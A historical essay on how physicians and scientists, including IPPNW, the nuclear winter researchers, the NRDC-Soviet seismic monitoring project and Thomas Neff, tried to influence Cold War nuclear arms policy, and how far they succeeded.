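Bernard Lown, later a co-founder of IPPNW, took up the subject of nuclear war after hearing a talk by the British peace campaigner Philip Noel-Baker. He decided that "sudden nuclear death" mattered even more than the sudden cardiac death he was studying (Miller, 2018, *Chain Reactions*). Doctors from the Boston area began meeting at his house and formed Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR). In May 1962 they published a series of articles on nuclear war in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

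The doctors took their scenario from a committee of the US Congress, which made it hard to accuse them of inventing an extreme case. In this scenario, a 20-megaton bomb explodes at ground level in Boston and an 8-megaton bomb hits an air base to the north-west. They estimated the damage from data on Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the firestorm that conventional bombs had started in Hamburg. The Boston explosion would destroy everything within four miles, including most of the area's hospitals. People in shelters up to 15 miles away would probably die too, as buildings collapsed on them or fires used up their oxygen. Of the 3.3 to 3.7 million people in greater Boston, about two million would die at once and another million would need treatment.

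The doctors then asked who would treat the injured. *A Public Health Concern*, a 1983 brochure from the Massachusetts Department of Public Health, extends the 1962 calculations to the whole state. It assumes 20-megaton explosions in Boston, Worcester and Springfield, which would injure about 2.2 million people. Of the state's 11,283 physicians, 8,888 lived around those cities. If only the other 2,395 survived, and all were fit to work, each would have more than 900 patients. A doctor who gave every patient 15 minutes and worked 16 hours a day would need two weeks to see them all once, by which time many would be dead. The bombs would also destroy 81 of the state's 127 acute-care hospitals.

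Lown and two co-authors warned in 1962 that after a nuclear attack, doctors would face constant requests for euthanasia and their codes of ethics would be little help. The three concluded that doctors should work to prevent an attack, as "a new area of preventive medicine", because they could do so little after one. Lown was still using almost the same phrase in 1981.

This conclusion depends on the size of the attack. The brochure also describes a single one-megaton explosion at the air base, which would kill about 150,000 people and injure 300,000. Many more doctors would survive that attack, and a supporter of civil defence could reasonably argue that shelters and planning would save lives. The historian Paula Michaels makes a point related to Miller's, that deciding whether to count the surviving doctors is a political act.

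The brochure is nevertheless good evidence that the doctors' explanation persuaded some officials, although they worked in a state health department, which has no control over nuclear weapons. More than twenty years after the articles appeared, the department cited them, called nuclear war the "last epidemic" and treated preventing it as part of its job.

### Keeping to medicine

PSR declined during the Vietnam War. In 1978 the paediatrician Helen Caldicott and the psychiatrist Eric Chivian revived its name for a campaign about nuclear power, and soon turned to nuclear war. The same year James Muller, a young cardiologist who had studied in Moscow, suggested to Lown that American and Soviet doctors hold conferences on the arms race. Lown wrote to his Soviet colleague Yevgeny Chazov twice in 1979. He waited until October for an answer, according to *Origins of International Physicians for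 the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Abrams, 1994), a history based largely on Muller's diaries.

In March 1980, the Soviet government decided to help. PSR had sent President Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, an open letter stating that nobody could win a nuclear war. Only Brezhnev replied. The Soviet ambassador told the American doctors that Moscow would support their conference, but would not issue an invitation in case people called it propaganda. Caldicott wanted to criticise the White House for its silence. Muller thought this would make PSR look like a Soviet pawn, and refused to board the plane to Washington until she promised not to.

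The new federation, IPPNW, nearly collapsed at its founding meeting in Geneva that December. To show the Soviet doctors the opposition he faced at home, Muller read from two letters in which American physicians refused to take part. One physician asked why Moscow would listen to its doctors if it would not listen to the physicist Andrei Sakharov, a prominent critic of the Soviet government. Mikhail Kuzin, a Soviet surgeon, shouted at Muller, drew a map of the American bases around the Soviet Union, and walked out. At dinner Kuzin told Muller that the Soviet doctors had the same kind of problems, and that "we have to stick to the medical path".

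The founders agreed to discuss only nuclear war and its prevention, and never to criticise one superpower without the other. These rules kept the Soviet doctors in the group and gave the Americans some protection from accusations of disloyalty. They also kept both groups to a subject on which the public trusted them.

The approach gave them access to Soviet television. In June 1982 American and Soviet doctors discussed the medical effects of nuclear war in an unedited programme that, by IPPNW's count, 100 million Soviet viewers saw. American networks refused to show it, according to IPPNW's *Studies, reports, other print resources (chronological)*, though the organisation says it was later broadcast in the United States. The message may have reached that many Soviet viewers, but they could not change Soviet policy by voting.

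Membership figures are also weak evidence of the group's appeal. Of IPPNW's roughly 145,000 members in 1985, about 60,000 were in the Soviet Union, where a doctor who joined was following official policy. The American branch, with roughly 30,000 members, is better evidence because nobody there had to join. Muller believed that the doctors had set off the wider American protest movement of the early 1980s, but he noted in his diary that *Newsweek*'s April 1982 cover story on the movement left them off its list of leading figures.

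### The Sakharov letter

After IPPNW won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 1985, journalists learned that Chazov had signed a 1973 letter against Sakharov. According to the Nobel Foundation, the signatories called Sakharov a "tool for enemy propaganda". Sakharov won the peace prize in 1975, and in 1985 he was living in internal exile in the closed city of Gorky. Leaders of ten European Christian Democratic parties, including the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, asked the Nobel committee to reconsider.

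American diplomats in Moscow called IPPNW's Soviet branch "a propaganda outfit", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nobel Peace Prize Won by Anti-War Physicians* (1985). A second Los Angeles Times report on the prize, filed from Moscow, explained the charge. Chazov was a deputy health minister and sat on the Communist Party's Central Committee. The Soviet doctors blamed the United States for the arms race and did not criticise the new Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe. They departed from official policy on one point, joining Western colleagues in arguing that civil defence offered little protection. They made that argument at meetings in the West, but the paper reported that the Soviet public had not heard it.

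IPPNW answered that it had a single purpose, and that divisive political issues would break the medical consensus its work depended on. Muller had examined the heart tracings of Sakharov's wife, Elena Bonner, and passed requests from the family to Chazov. At the award ceremony, Lown and the chairman of the Nobel committee both argued that survival is the most basic human right.

The best-known reply came when a Soviet television journalist, Lev Novikov, collapsed with a cardiac arrest while reporters in Oslo were questioning Chazov about the letter. American and Soviet doctors revived him together, and Lown told the room that they had just seen a parable of the movement. Some sceptics suggested that the collapse was staged, a charge Lown called "perverse", TIME reported. Novikov survived, and the episode won IPPNW a good deal of sympathy, though it had no bearing on the letter Chazov had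 signed.

The historian Lawrence Wittner defends Chazov in *Another Nobel Controversy* (2009), writing that he hesitated to join because he feared trouble with the authorities and the loss of a hospital he was building. Party conservatives did object, but Chazov escaped their anger because he was the personal doctor of several ageing leaders. This makes it unlikely that he was simply carrying out an order. He could still have been useful to his government, however, and the Soviet press gave IPPNW warm support.

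IPPNW was most exposed to the charge when it moved from medicine to policy. In 1985, despite its founding rule against taking sides on specific policies, it called for an end to nuclear tests, and Lown said he "welcomes and fully endorses" the testing moratorium that Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had just begun. Lown, a cardiologist, also insisted that other countries could detect underground explosions. He was right about most of them, but his medical expertise gave his opinion no special weight on a question of seismology.

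### Did the doctors persuade Gorbachev?

IPPNW claims that Lown and Chazov helped persuade Gorbachev to extend the moratorium. They met him in December 1985, shortly after the Nobel ceremony, and he extended it in January, so the timing is consistent with the claim. The organisation also points out that it called for a moratorium a few weeks before he announced the first one.

The earlier announcement is weak evidence of the doctors' influence. In October 1985 Lown was still hoping for a first meeting with Gorbachev, so any influence before then would have had to pass through Chazov. Chazov was well placed to pass on the doctors' views but also, as a member of the Central Committee, to hear what the government was planning. The idea may have travelled from the government to the doctors.

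The claim about the extension is more plausible because it concerns a particular meeting and a decision made soon afterwards. But the two men were asking Gorbachev to continue a policy he had already chosen, which put the United States in an awkward position as long as the Americans kept testing. Other foreign visitors, including physicists, wanted the same thing. The claim comes from people who were at the meeting, and nobody has produced Soviet minutes in which Gorbachev or his advisers cite the doctors' arguments as a reason. The Nobel Prize and the meeting may have made it slightly easier for him to justify the extension to his generals, but on this evidence he would probably have extended the moratorium without them.

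The US government was not persuaded. President Reagan wrote to IPPNW that a nuclear war could not be won and that he wanted nuclear weapons eliminated, but his administration kept testing them.

### Nuclear winter

Lown and Chazov were in Geneva to give a news conference on how a nuclear war would affect the climate when they heard about the prize. The doctors of 1962 had described an attack on one city, so people elsewhere could imagine sending help. By 1985, IPPNW was telling audiences that there might be nowhere for help to come from.

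In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that a nuclear war would start enormous fires whose smoke could block much of the sunlight. Five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, then estimated how cold it would get. Their paper, *Nuclear Winter* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1983), appeared in *Science* in December 1983.

Climate scientists had to estimate how many cities would burn, how much smoke the fires would produce, how much of it would rise above the rain that would wash it out, and how much sunlight it would absorb. Small changes in the amount of smoke matter a great deal because the share of direct sunlight that gets through falls exponentially as the cloud's "optical depth", a measure of its thickness, increases. At an optical depth of 2, about 14 per cent of the light gets through. Doubling the smoke raises the depth to 4, which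 lets through less than 2 per cent.

In the main scenario, a war with 5,000 megatons of explosions produced about 225 million tonnes of smoke. The researchers found that wars of several thousand megatons could lower land temperatures to between −15°C and −25°C. They also found that 100 megatons, a small fraction of each superpower's arsenal, might be enough to cause months of frost, even in summer, if the bombs fell on cities.

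Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air above dry land. It had no winds to spread the smoke unevenly, no seasons, and no oceans to keep the continents warm. They said the oceans would reduce the cooling, especially near coasts, but their model could not calculate by how much.

In Moscow, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov of the Academy of Sciences' Computing Centre ran a three-dimensional model that included winds and oceans, and also found severe cooling. However, they had adapted an American climate model and taken their smoke estimates from the American work. Their result therefore supported the claim that the smoke would cause cooling, but did not test how much smoke there would be. The work may have mattered more politically, since Soviet leaders could hear the warning from their own scientists, as they had with the argument against missile defence.

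### Publicity before agreement

In October 1983, before the paper appeared, Sagan described its findings in *Parade*, a magazine that came with millions of Sunday newspapers. The next day, the scientists opened a conference in Washington with a satellite link to colleagues in Moscow. Other specialists had reviewed the work at a private meeting that spring, but researchers elsewhere had not had a chance to test it. Sagan also immediately used the findings to argue in *Foreign Affairs* that the superpowers should cut their arsenals until they were too small to cause a nuclear winter.

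The estimates soon became milder. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, climate scientists in Colorado, used a three-dimensional model that included oceans and the removal of some smoke by rain. In a 1986 article in *Foreign Affairs*, they concluded that the original global catastrophe was extremely unlikely, and journalists began to write about a "nuclear autumn". The two scientists still thought damage to harvests could kill more people than the bombs. In 1990 the original team published a revision that put midsummer cooling at an average of 10 to 20 degrees over land in the northern middle latitudes. Its 1983 figures had implied roughly 30 to 40 degrees.

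A correction of this size is normal for a new field, and 10 degrees of cooling in July would still ruin most grain harvests. But the public had heard the most frightening number first, from Sagan, who was famous and wanted disarmament, so critics could present each revision as a retreat. In 1986 the meteorologist Kerry Emanuel complained in *Nature* that the research had a reputation for lacking scientific integrity. Sagan made matters worse in 1991 by warning that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might damage harvests across South Asia. The smoke stayed too low to do so. Many people took the episode as a refutation, although scattered oil wells are a poor test of a burning city.

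The St. Louis survey, by contrast, began with a modest result that anyone could compare with the milk figures, and its later numbers were higher.

Sagan still had reason not to wait. If his team had kept quiet until 1990, it would have missed the years when Reagan and Gorbachev were negotiating. The publicity also drew in other research groups, whose models exposed the errors. The scientists could have had most of these benefits with fewer drawbacks if they had given the public a range of temperatures and explained which assumptions produced the worst ones. Sagan's disarmament proposal most needed agreement first, because it depended on a precise threshold.

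In 1985 the US Defense Department accepted scientists' warning that nuclear war could cause a nuclear winter, but argued that this strengthened the case for deterrence and for Reagan's planned missile defence.

The strongest evidence of influence comes from Gorbachev. In a 2000 interview with the journalist Mark Hertsgaard, he said that Russian and American models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus" to act. Unlike most people who make such claims, he had made the decisions himself, and he had no need to share the credit with scientists. But he was speaking more than a decade later, and he did not link the models to a particular treaty or name a decision that he would have made differently without them. He also had economic reasons to reduce military spending, and the Chernobyl reactor disaster of 1986 had shown him the effects of a release of radioactivity much smaller than a nuclear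 war would cause. The models probably added to his conviction that nobody could win a nuclear war.

Modern climate models have revived the more severe estimates. Alan Robock and colleagues calculated in 2007 that 150 million tonnes of smoke would cool the planet by 7 to 8 degrees, and that much of the cooling would last a decade. A 2012 report by IPPNW warned that more than two billion people might face famine after a smaller war, between India and Pakistan. It drew on studies in which such a war would put nearly seven million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere.

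The dispute is now mostly about the fires. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated such a fire in 2018 and found that little of the soot from a regional war would reach the stratosphere, where it could stay for years. Robock's group replied that Reisner's team had chosen an area with too little to burn. Because such estimates differ so much, the possible death toll is extremely uncertain. *Raising Our Voices against Nuclear War* (Matsubara, 2023) summarises a 2023 editorial, published in 137 medical journals, that put the number of people killed or severely injured at anywhere from 120 million to 6 billion.

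In 2025 the US National Academies reviewed the environmental effects of nuclear war at the request of Congress and found large uncertainties at most stages of the calculation, from how much material in a modern city would burn to how high the smoke would rise. That May, the World Health Assembly voted 84 to 14, with 28 abstentions, to update its assessment of what nuclear war would do to public health. IPPNW had lobbied for the update. The United Nations has also appointed an independent panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war, over the objections of Britain, France and Russia. The panel is due to report in 2027.

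## What did joint measurements at weapons sites achieve?

In the mid-1980s, a group of American and Soviet physicists took instruments to sites where the superpowers tested or kept nuclear weapons, to find out what each side could detect. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) is the fullest account, written by three of the organisers. Documents from the time confirm many of their dates, but their view of what the work achieved should be treated with more caution, because historians give other reasons for the same events and some American officials thought little of the project.

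### A committee with access to Gorbachev

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for a space-based defence against missiles. Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, responded by organising the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat. Its members wrote an open letter asking American scientists whether they still opposed missile defence, as they had before the ABM Treaty. Jeremy Stone and Frank von Hippel of the Federation of American Scientists replied that they did, and flew to Moscow that November to talk. More visits followed in both directions. In a group interview, Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025), von Hippel said the federation's name may have helped, because it sounded like a federation of all American scientists even though it had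 only 5,000 members.

Velikhov was a valuable contact because American physicists who convinced him of something could expect Mikhail Gorbachev to hear about it. Velikhov had developed high-powered lasers, which interested the military, and Soviet leaders had asked him to help review proposals for missile defence. In December 1984 the party's Central Committee sent him to Britain with Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader three months later and kept him as a close adviser.

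Some Soviet weapons designers wanted a system like SDI, and a senior figure in the missile industry had proposed putting interceptors in orbit. Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Space Research Institute and was Velikhov's deputy on the committee, led several studies that advised against it. They recommended countermeasures that would defeat an American system at much lower cost. In *The paradox of state strength* (1995), Evangelista counts missile defence among the successes of these East-West contacts. But Velikhov knew the weaknesses of lasers from his own work, and internal reviews had already found serious flaws in the Soviet proposals. The Americans probably strengthened a conclusion that the Soviet scientists could have reached alone.

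### Could a country hide a test?

Gorbachev's first arms control initiative was to stop Soviet underground nuclear tests from 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He planned to resume at the end of the year unless the United States stopped too, but extended the moratorium several times, once soon after meeting the doctors Lown and Chazov. The Reagan administration refused to join, arguing that nobody could verify a ban and that the United States had to test its weapons to be sure they worked.

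The argument about verification relied partly on the old claim that a country could muffle an explosion in a large cavern. By 1985 both the United States and the Soviet Union had tried this. In a Russian history, *The Soviet-American Project to Monitor Underground Nuclear Tests*, Amramina and Pilipenko (2018) report that an American explosion in a Mississippi salt cavity in 1966 produced a signal weaker than normal by a factor of about 60, while theory had predicted about 200. A larger Soviet explosion in 1976 achieved a factor of only about 30. The American cavity also muffled rapid vibrations less than slow ones.

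Rapid vibrations also help distinguish a bomb from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards almost instantly from a small space, while an earthquake releases its energy as a longer stretch of rock slips. The explosion therefore puts a larger share of its energy into high frequencies. On 14 September 1979, instruments in Norway recorded a distant earthquake and a half-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan at nearly the same time. The earthquake dominated the record between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz (vibrations per second), but the explosion stood out as a tall, narrow spike between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz.

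High-frequency seismic waves are weak, so the instruments that record them work best in quiet places on hard rock. *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1987) cites a calculation that 40 high-frequency stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could monitor a ban on tests above one kiloton, even if the Soviet Union muffled the explosions in caverns. The calculation assumed that Soviet rock carried vibrations of 30 to 40 hertz efficiently, which American seismologists had never been able to measure near the test site in Kazakhstan.

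### Three stations near Semipalatinsk

At a conference in Copenhagen in October 1985, Velikhov suggested that scientists set up a private laboratory to detect nuclear explosions. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, was developing a similar plan to monitor U.S. and Soviet test sites. The participants are unsure whether the two men came up with the idea independently. Von Hippel thinks another member of the Soviet committee may have told Velikhov about Cochran's plan.

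Cochran presented the plan at a workshop in Moscow on 22 May 1986. Velikhov had just returned from Chernobyl, where he had received a large dose of radiation while helping to contain the accident, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). He obtained the Soviet government's approval and, on 28 May, signed an agreement with NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind, for American and Soviet scientists to jointly run three seismic stations around each country's main test site. Velikhov urged the Americans to start within about a month.

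NRDC had a plan but no seismologists, so Charles Archambeau of the University of Colorado found a team, mostly at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in San Diego, which also lent much of the equipment. NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks. The seismologists landed in Moscow on 4 July and set up the first station, at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, on 9 July. By the end of August they had three stations, each about 200 kilometres from the Semipalatinsk test site. In 1987 they added more sensitive instruments in boreholes up to 100 metres deep, where there was less surface noise.

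According to Amramina and Pilipenko, both the Soviet defence ministry and the ministry that built nuclear weapons opposed agreements with the United States on monitoring tests. Velikhov still got approval in under a week, which is strong evidence of his influence. However, Gorbachev had already promised that verification would not stand in the way of a ban, so Velikhov was not asking him to reverse a policy.

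American officials were less welcoming. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, publicly criticised the project, although NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) describes quiet help from others in the government. The group got an export licence for its equipment in little more than a week. But when Soviet seismologists came that November to choose sites around the Nevada test site, their visas lasted seven days and barred them from visiting the sites unless they first watched an American nuclear test. Officials planned to use that test to demonstrate CORRTEX, Reagan's preferred method of measuring tests, which uses a cable buried close to the bomb. The Soviet scientists declined, and chose their sites in California from slides, maps and rock samples. Evangelista attributes this uneven treatment to a decentralised government in which junior officials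 applied routine rules.

The Soviet government imposed its own limits. It resumed testing on 26 February 1987, and before each test an officer flew to the stations to switch off the instruments and seal them. That spring they were off about half the time. The Soviet side argued that the project was meant to check compliance with a ban, so it did not need to record tests. The shutdowns weakened the demonstration because they let the Soviet government control what the instruments recorded. But NRDC now received notice of Soviet tests, which the Soviet Union had not previously announced.

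To check the equipment, the scientists set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tonnes. Two minutes before one of them, the recorder in Kazakhstan began to move. Many of those watching thought the charge had gone off early, but a seismologist from San Diego immediately recognised a distant earthquake. The explosion came on time, and its waves arrived about 25 seconds later. Amramina and Pilipenko report that three stations at this distance could detect explosions as small as 0.01 kilotons on the test site and locate them to within three to five kilometres.

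The project also helped to answer the Reagan administration's accusation that the Soviet Union had broken a 1974 treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons. The United States had signed the treaty but not ratified it. Some American estimates had not fully allowed for differences between the rock in Nevada and Kazakhstan. The Kazakh rock weakens seismic waves less, so an explosion there produces a signal more than twice as strong as an equal explosion in Nevada would at the same distance. If the signal grows in proportion to the explosion, a legal 100-kiloton test in Kazakhstan would look like a 200-kiloton test in Nevada.

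In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Amramina and Pilipenko conclude from these and the earlier measurements that Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk had never exceeded the limit. Both are affiliated with the Moscow institute that ran the Soviet half of the project, but American seismologists such as Lynn Sykes had reached much the same conclusion from other data.

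### What changed in Washington

On 8 August 1986, a month after the first station opened, the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to stop American tests above one kiloton for a year. The halt would apply only if the Soviet Union also stopped and accepted monitoring. Neither chamber of Congress had approved a binding test ban before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Atom Test Moratorium* (1986).

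NRDC claimed that its project had led to the vote by persuading moderates such as Les Aspin, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, that Soviet attitudes to verification might be changing. The claim is plausible. Christopher Paine, a congressional aide who had attended the Moscow workshop, worked on the measure with its sponsors and arranged for Cochran to brief several undecided Democrats. Aspin argued that the ban would test whether the Soviet offer was genuine.

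But the House had taken up a non-binding test-ban resolution in February, three months before the agreement with Velikhov. Democrats were also using the same defence bill to cut SDI and restrict other weapons. Henry Hyde, a Republican, said Aspin had backed the ban to placate liberals on his committee. Some moderates may have demanded a halt instead of asking for talks because of the stations, but a few briefings can hardly account for a majority of 79.

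Reagan answered the vote in a radio address (Reagan Library, 1986). He said testing kept American weapons safe and reliable, and recalled that the Soviet Union had broken an earlier moratorium in 1961. He did not mention the difficulty of detecting tests, and better seismology could not show whether the weapons needed testing to stay reliable.

The House gave up the ban in October, just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik. The Los Angeles Times' *House Democrats Give In to Reagan on Arms Control* reported that Democrats feared Reagan would blame them for undermining the talks. In exchange, Reagan promised to send the 1974 treaty and a related one to the Senate, and to seek talks on a full ban once both were in force with better verification. The House approved similar bans by 234 to 187 in 1987 and by 214 to 186 in 1988, so support did not grow as the evidence from Kazakhstan accumulated.

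The two governments settled their dispute over the 1974 treaty in June 1990. A new protocol allowed inspections at test sites and gave each country access to data from three seismic stations on the other's territory. These measures closely resembled what the scientists had demonstrated, but they regulated tests and did not stop them.

Congress forced a halt in October 1992, when President George H. W. Bush signed a law that suspended American tests and required negotiations on a complete ban. Von Hippel and his co-authors present the law as the end of an effort that began with the 1986 vote. By 1992, however, the Soviet Union no longer existed and the case for new American warheads was much weaker, which probably explains most of the extra support in the Senate.

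There is better evidence that the scientists influenced the next president, Bill Clinton. Evangelista writes that Clinton's reversal of the Reagan and Bush policy on testing owed "a great deal" to Paine, Cochran and von Hippel. Evangelista had no stake in their reputation, though his history of the seismic project relies partly on an article by von Hippel and conversations with Paine.

Negotiators completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. It is not in force because nine of the countries that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so. Von Hippel and his co-authors report that every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has nonetheless complied with it since 1998. Both Trump administrations have accused Russia and China of carrying out small tests. The three physicists say the United States has offered no evidence against Russia and ambiguous seismic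 evidence against China.

### Why the stations worked better than papers

Seismologists learned little from the experiment, as participants admitted to Amramina and Pilipenko. Specialists had already described the difference between the two countries' rock, and some had argued in print since the early 1980s that a test ban could be verified. *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, an article from those years, explains how surface waves help distinguish explosions from earthquakes.

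Papers like this had little effect because experts disagreed, and officials could choose the estimate that suited them. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a ban treated ordinary uncertainties in the measurements as a fatal flaw in the method. Cochran says that most politicians do not read technical papers and that those who do have usually made up their minds, whereas a demonstration can reach the front page of *The New York Times*.

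Publicity was only part of the first station's value. Members of Congress also wanted to know whether the Soviet Union would let foreigners put instruments near its secret sites. Seismologists could calculate that 25 stations would be enough, but not whether Moscow would allow even one. The first station's opening showed that it would, so the station could matter in a vote held before it had produced much data.

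By the same reasoning, sceptics can fairly object that Gorbachev chose what to open and had political reasons for doing so. One American scientist told the Los Angeles Times (*2 UCSD Scientists Will Check Soviet Nuclear Tests*) that he strongly suspected the Soviet Union had motives beyond science, but still expected valuable results. Three stations around one test site could not monitor the rest of a very large country. Von Hippel thinks the visits were also meant to show Gorbachev's opponents at home that the rest of the world supported him.

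Opening a site could nevertheless weaken the Soviet government's position. In 1987 Velikhov took a group that included three members of Congress to an unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. American officials had said that it broke the ABM Treaty and could guide a missile defence in battle. The visitors worked out from the spacing of its receivers that its wavelength was too long to guide a missile defence. They also doubted the Soviet claim that it was meant to track objects in space. It was an early-warning radar in a place where the treaty did not allow one. Two years later the Soviet government admitted the violation and began to demolish the radar.

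### Finding a warhead on a ship

Velikhov, who had access to Gorbachev, could also pass mistakes on to him. In 1987 the Soviet Union wanted to limit nuclear-armed cruise missiles on ships, but American negotiators objected that nobody could tell them from conventional ones without intrusive inspections. A Soviet institute director told Velikhov that he could detect the warheads from kilometres away. He said neutrons from a warhead would make some of the argon in the air radioactive, leaving a trail behind the ship.

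Sagdeev wanted to calculate whether anyone could pick out such a faint trail from natural radiation. Velikhov replied that he had already told Gorbachev the problem was solved, and Gorbachev then announced the supposed breakthrough. Several senior scientists, including the head of a weapons laboratory, signed a letter saying the method could not work, but officials kept the letter from Gorbachev. Sagdeev and von Hippel then started a joint study of warhead detection, partly to repair the damage.

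The study led to an experiment in the Black Sea on 5 July 1989. The Soviet navy loaded a nuclear-armed cruise missile into a launcher on the cruiser *Slava*, and American and Soviet teams tested their detectors on it. A neutron detector strapped to a helicopter picked up the warhead from 70 metres away. It sensed neutrons from plutonium-240, which is present in small amounts in warheads. The American team's gamma-ray detector worked only when it was almost on top of the warhead, and the argon method failed.

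The results ruled out long-range detection but showed that inspectors could sometimes find a warhead without boarding the ship. The helicopter could not find every type of warhead, and Cochran doubted that it could find any on submarines or deep inside an aircraft carrier. Soviet helicopters had already used the technique to check American ships.

The experiment had little effect on policy. A Soviet negotiator there told Cochran that Moscow would remove nuclear weapons from its surface ships without any verification if Washington did the same. Cochran passed the offer on to General Colin Powell, who rejected it. In 1991 both governments promised to remove these weapons without making verification a condition, so they did not use the physicists' evidence that detection was possible.

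### Reactor fuel from Soviet warheads

The same group of scientists organised workshops from 1990 to 1993 on what to do with material from surplus warheads. At a workshop in Washington in October 1991, Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had studied the uranium market, approached Viktor Mikhailov, the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy. Neff proposed diluting highly enriched uranium from warheads and selling it as fuel for nuclear power stations. He published the idea in *The New York Times* that month, and it won support in the Clinton administration and from Pete Domenici, a Republican senator.

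From 1993 to 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium, which supplied about half the fuel for American nuclear power stations. The sales brought in roughly $17 billion. Von Hippel and his co-authors equate the uranium to about 20,000 warheads, or 25 kilograms each. They think the money may also have helped keep nuclear material off the black market, though nobody can know how much thieves would otherwise have taken.

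Neff's proposal is the clearest case of influence in this group of projects. Neff put a specific idea to the official responsible and published it within weeks, and both governments later carried it out. This account comes from people who helped organise the workshop, but they credit Neff rather than themselves. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a master's thesis at American University, also finds that contacts made before 1991 were among the main reasons American-Russian nuclear cooperation began well.

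The uranium came from warheads that Russia no longer wanted, so the deal was not the reason they were retired. Someone else might also have suggested the sale eventually, since Russia needed money and American power companies needed fuel. But the economic collapse had already begun, and even a few years' delay would have left more weapons uranium in poorly funded stores.

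## Why did some expert networks succeed and others fail?

Thomas Neff persuaded two governments to turn warheads into reactor fuel, although few people outside the uranium trade had heard of him. Between 1944 and 1946, Niels Bohr and Leo Szilard each tried and failed to change how governments would handle the first atomic bombs, even though Bohr was one of the most famous scientists in the world and Szilard had helped start the American bomb project.

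### Bohr and Szilard

Bohr, a Danish Nobel laureate, escaped from occupied Denmark and advised the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. He wanted Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet Union that the project existed, hoping that wartime openness would help prevent a postwar arms race. In May 1944 he proposed this to Winston Churchill, who opposed any cooperation with the Soviet Union on the bomb. Churchill did allow him to send a report. In *Bohr Letter to Churchill*, Bohr (1944) described the project's progress and warned that the weapon would change relations between countries.

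President Roosevelt was friendlier when Bohr saw him that summer. He said he agreed about approaching the Soviet Union and expected Churchill to change his mind. In September the two leaders met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and signed a secret note about "tube alloys", their code name for the project. In the note, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, they rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb as a step towards agreeing on controls. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians.

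In Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, reports that he and General Leslie Groves, the military head of the project, saw little danger of Bohr giving away the project's more important secrets. But they also discussed how Bohr had come into contact with Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice who had helped him reach Roosevelt, so Bohr's best route to the president had become a security matter.

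Few experts in the later nuclear cases had access as good as Bohr's. But he was asking two wartime leaders to give up a secret they expected to be useful, and he had no way to show how Stalin would respond. Hardly anyone could argue with their decision because so few people knew about it. According to the U.S. State Department's edition of the note, the responsible American officials had no authenticated text after Roosevelt died, and the secretary of war asked the British for a photocopy.

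Bohr also had no Soviet partner like Evgeny Velikhov, who later filled that role for American physicists. When Soviet officials did approach Bohr, they wanted information. In a letter of November 1945, published by the Wilson Center, Lavrenty Beria, who oversaw the Soviet bomb project, told Stalin about a group he had sent to Denmark to get Bohr to tell them about the bomb. Its members pretended to be looking for stolen laboratory equipment. Beria had picked Bohr partly because he was known to favour the international exchange of scientific results.

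Szilard never got a meeting with the president. In the spring of 1945 he wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt, and he had just found someone to help deliver it when he heard that Roosevelt had died. He knew many people who knew Roosevelt, but hardly anyone around Harry Truman. In May he went to Washington and tried to persuade J. Robert Oppenheimer, one of four scientists advising on the use of the bomb, that the United States should not drop it on Japanese cities. Oppenheimer disagreed, and the four recommended using it immediately. Szilard then drafted a petition to Truman, but Truman probably never saw it, and it contradicted what his own scientific advisers had told him.

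Both men had more influence later, through other people. Bohr's ideas influenced Oppenheimer, who contributed to a 1946 American government report on international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union and the United States could not agree on a plan, and by then the wartime alliance was breaking down. Adler credits Szilard with anticipating much of the arms control thinking of the 1960s, including the case against missile defence.

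Experts can affect decisions without holding office. Neff held no office, and neither did the Americans who put seismometers in Kazakhstan.

### The paradox of state strength

The second failure is more surprising. After 1989, Soviet advocates of disarmament had more freedom than before, yet in *The paradox of state strength* Evangelista finds that they had less success in getting their policies adopted. The Communist Party had supervised scientists' foreign contacts so closely that in February 1960 the secretariat of its Central Committee considered whether a delegation should attend a Pugwash meeting on nuclear tests. After 1989 the Soviet Union had contested elections, a parliament that debated in public and a much freer press, and advocates of disarmament could travel, publish and organise.

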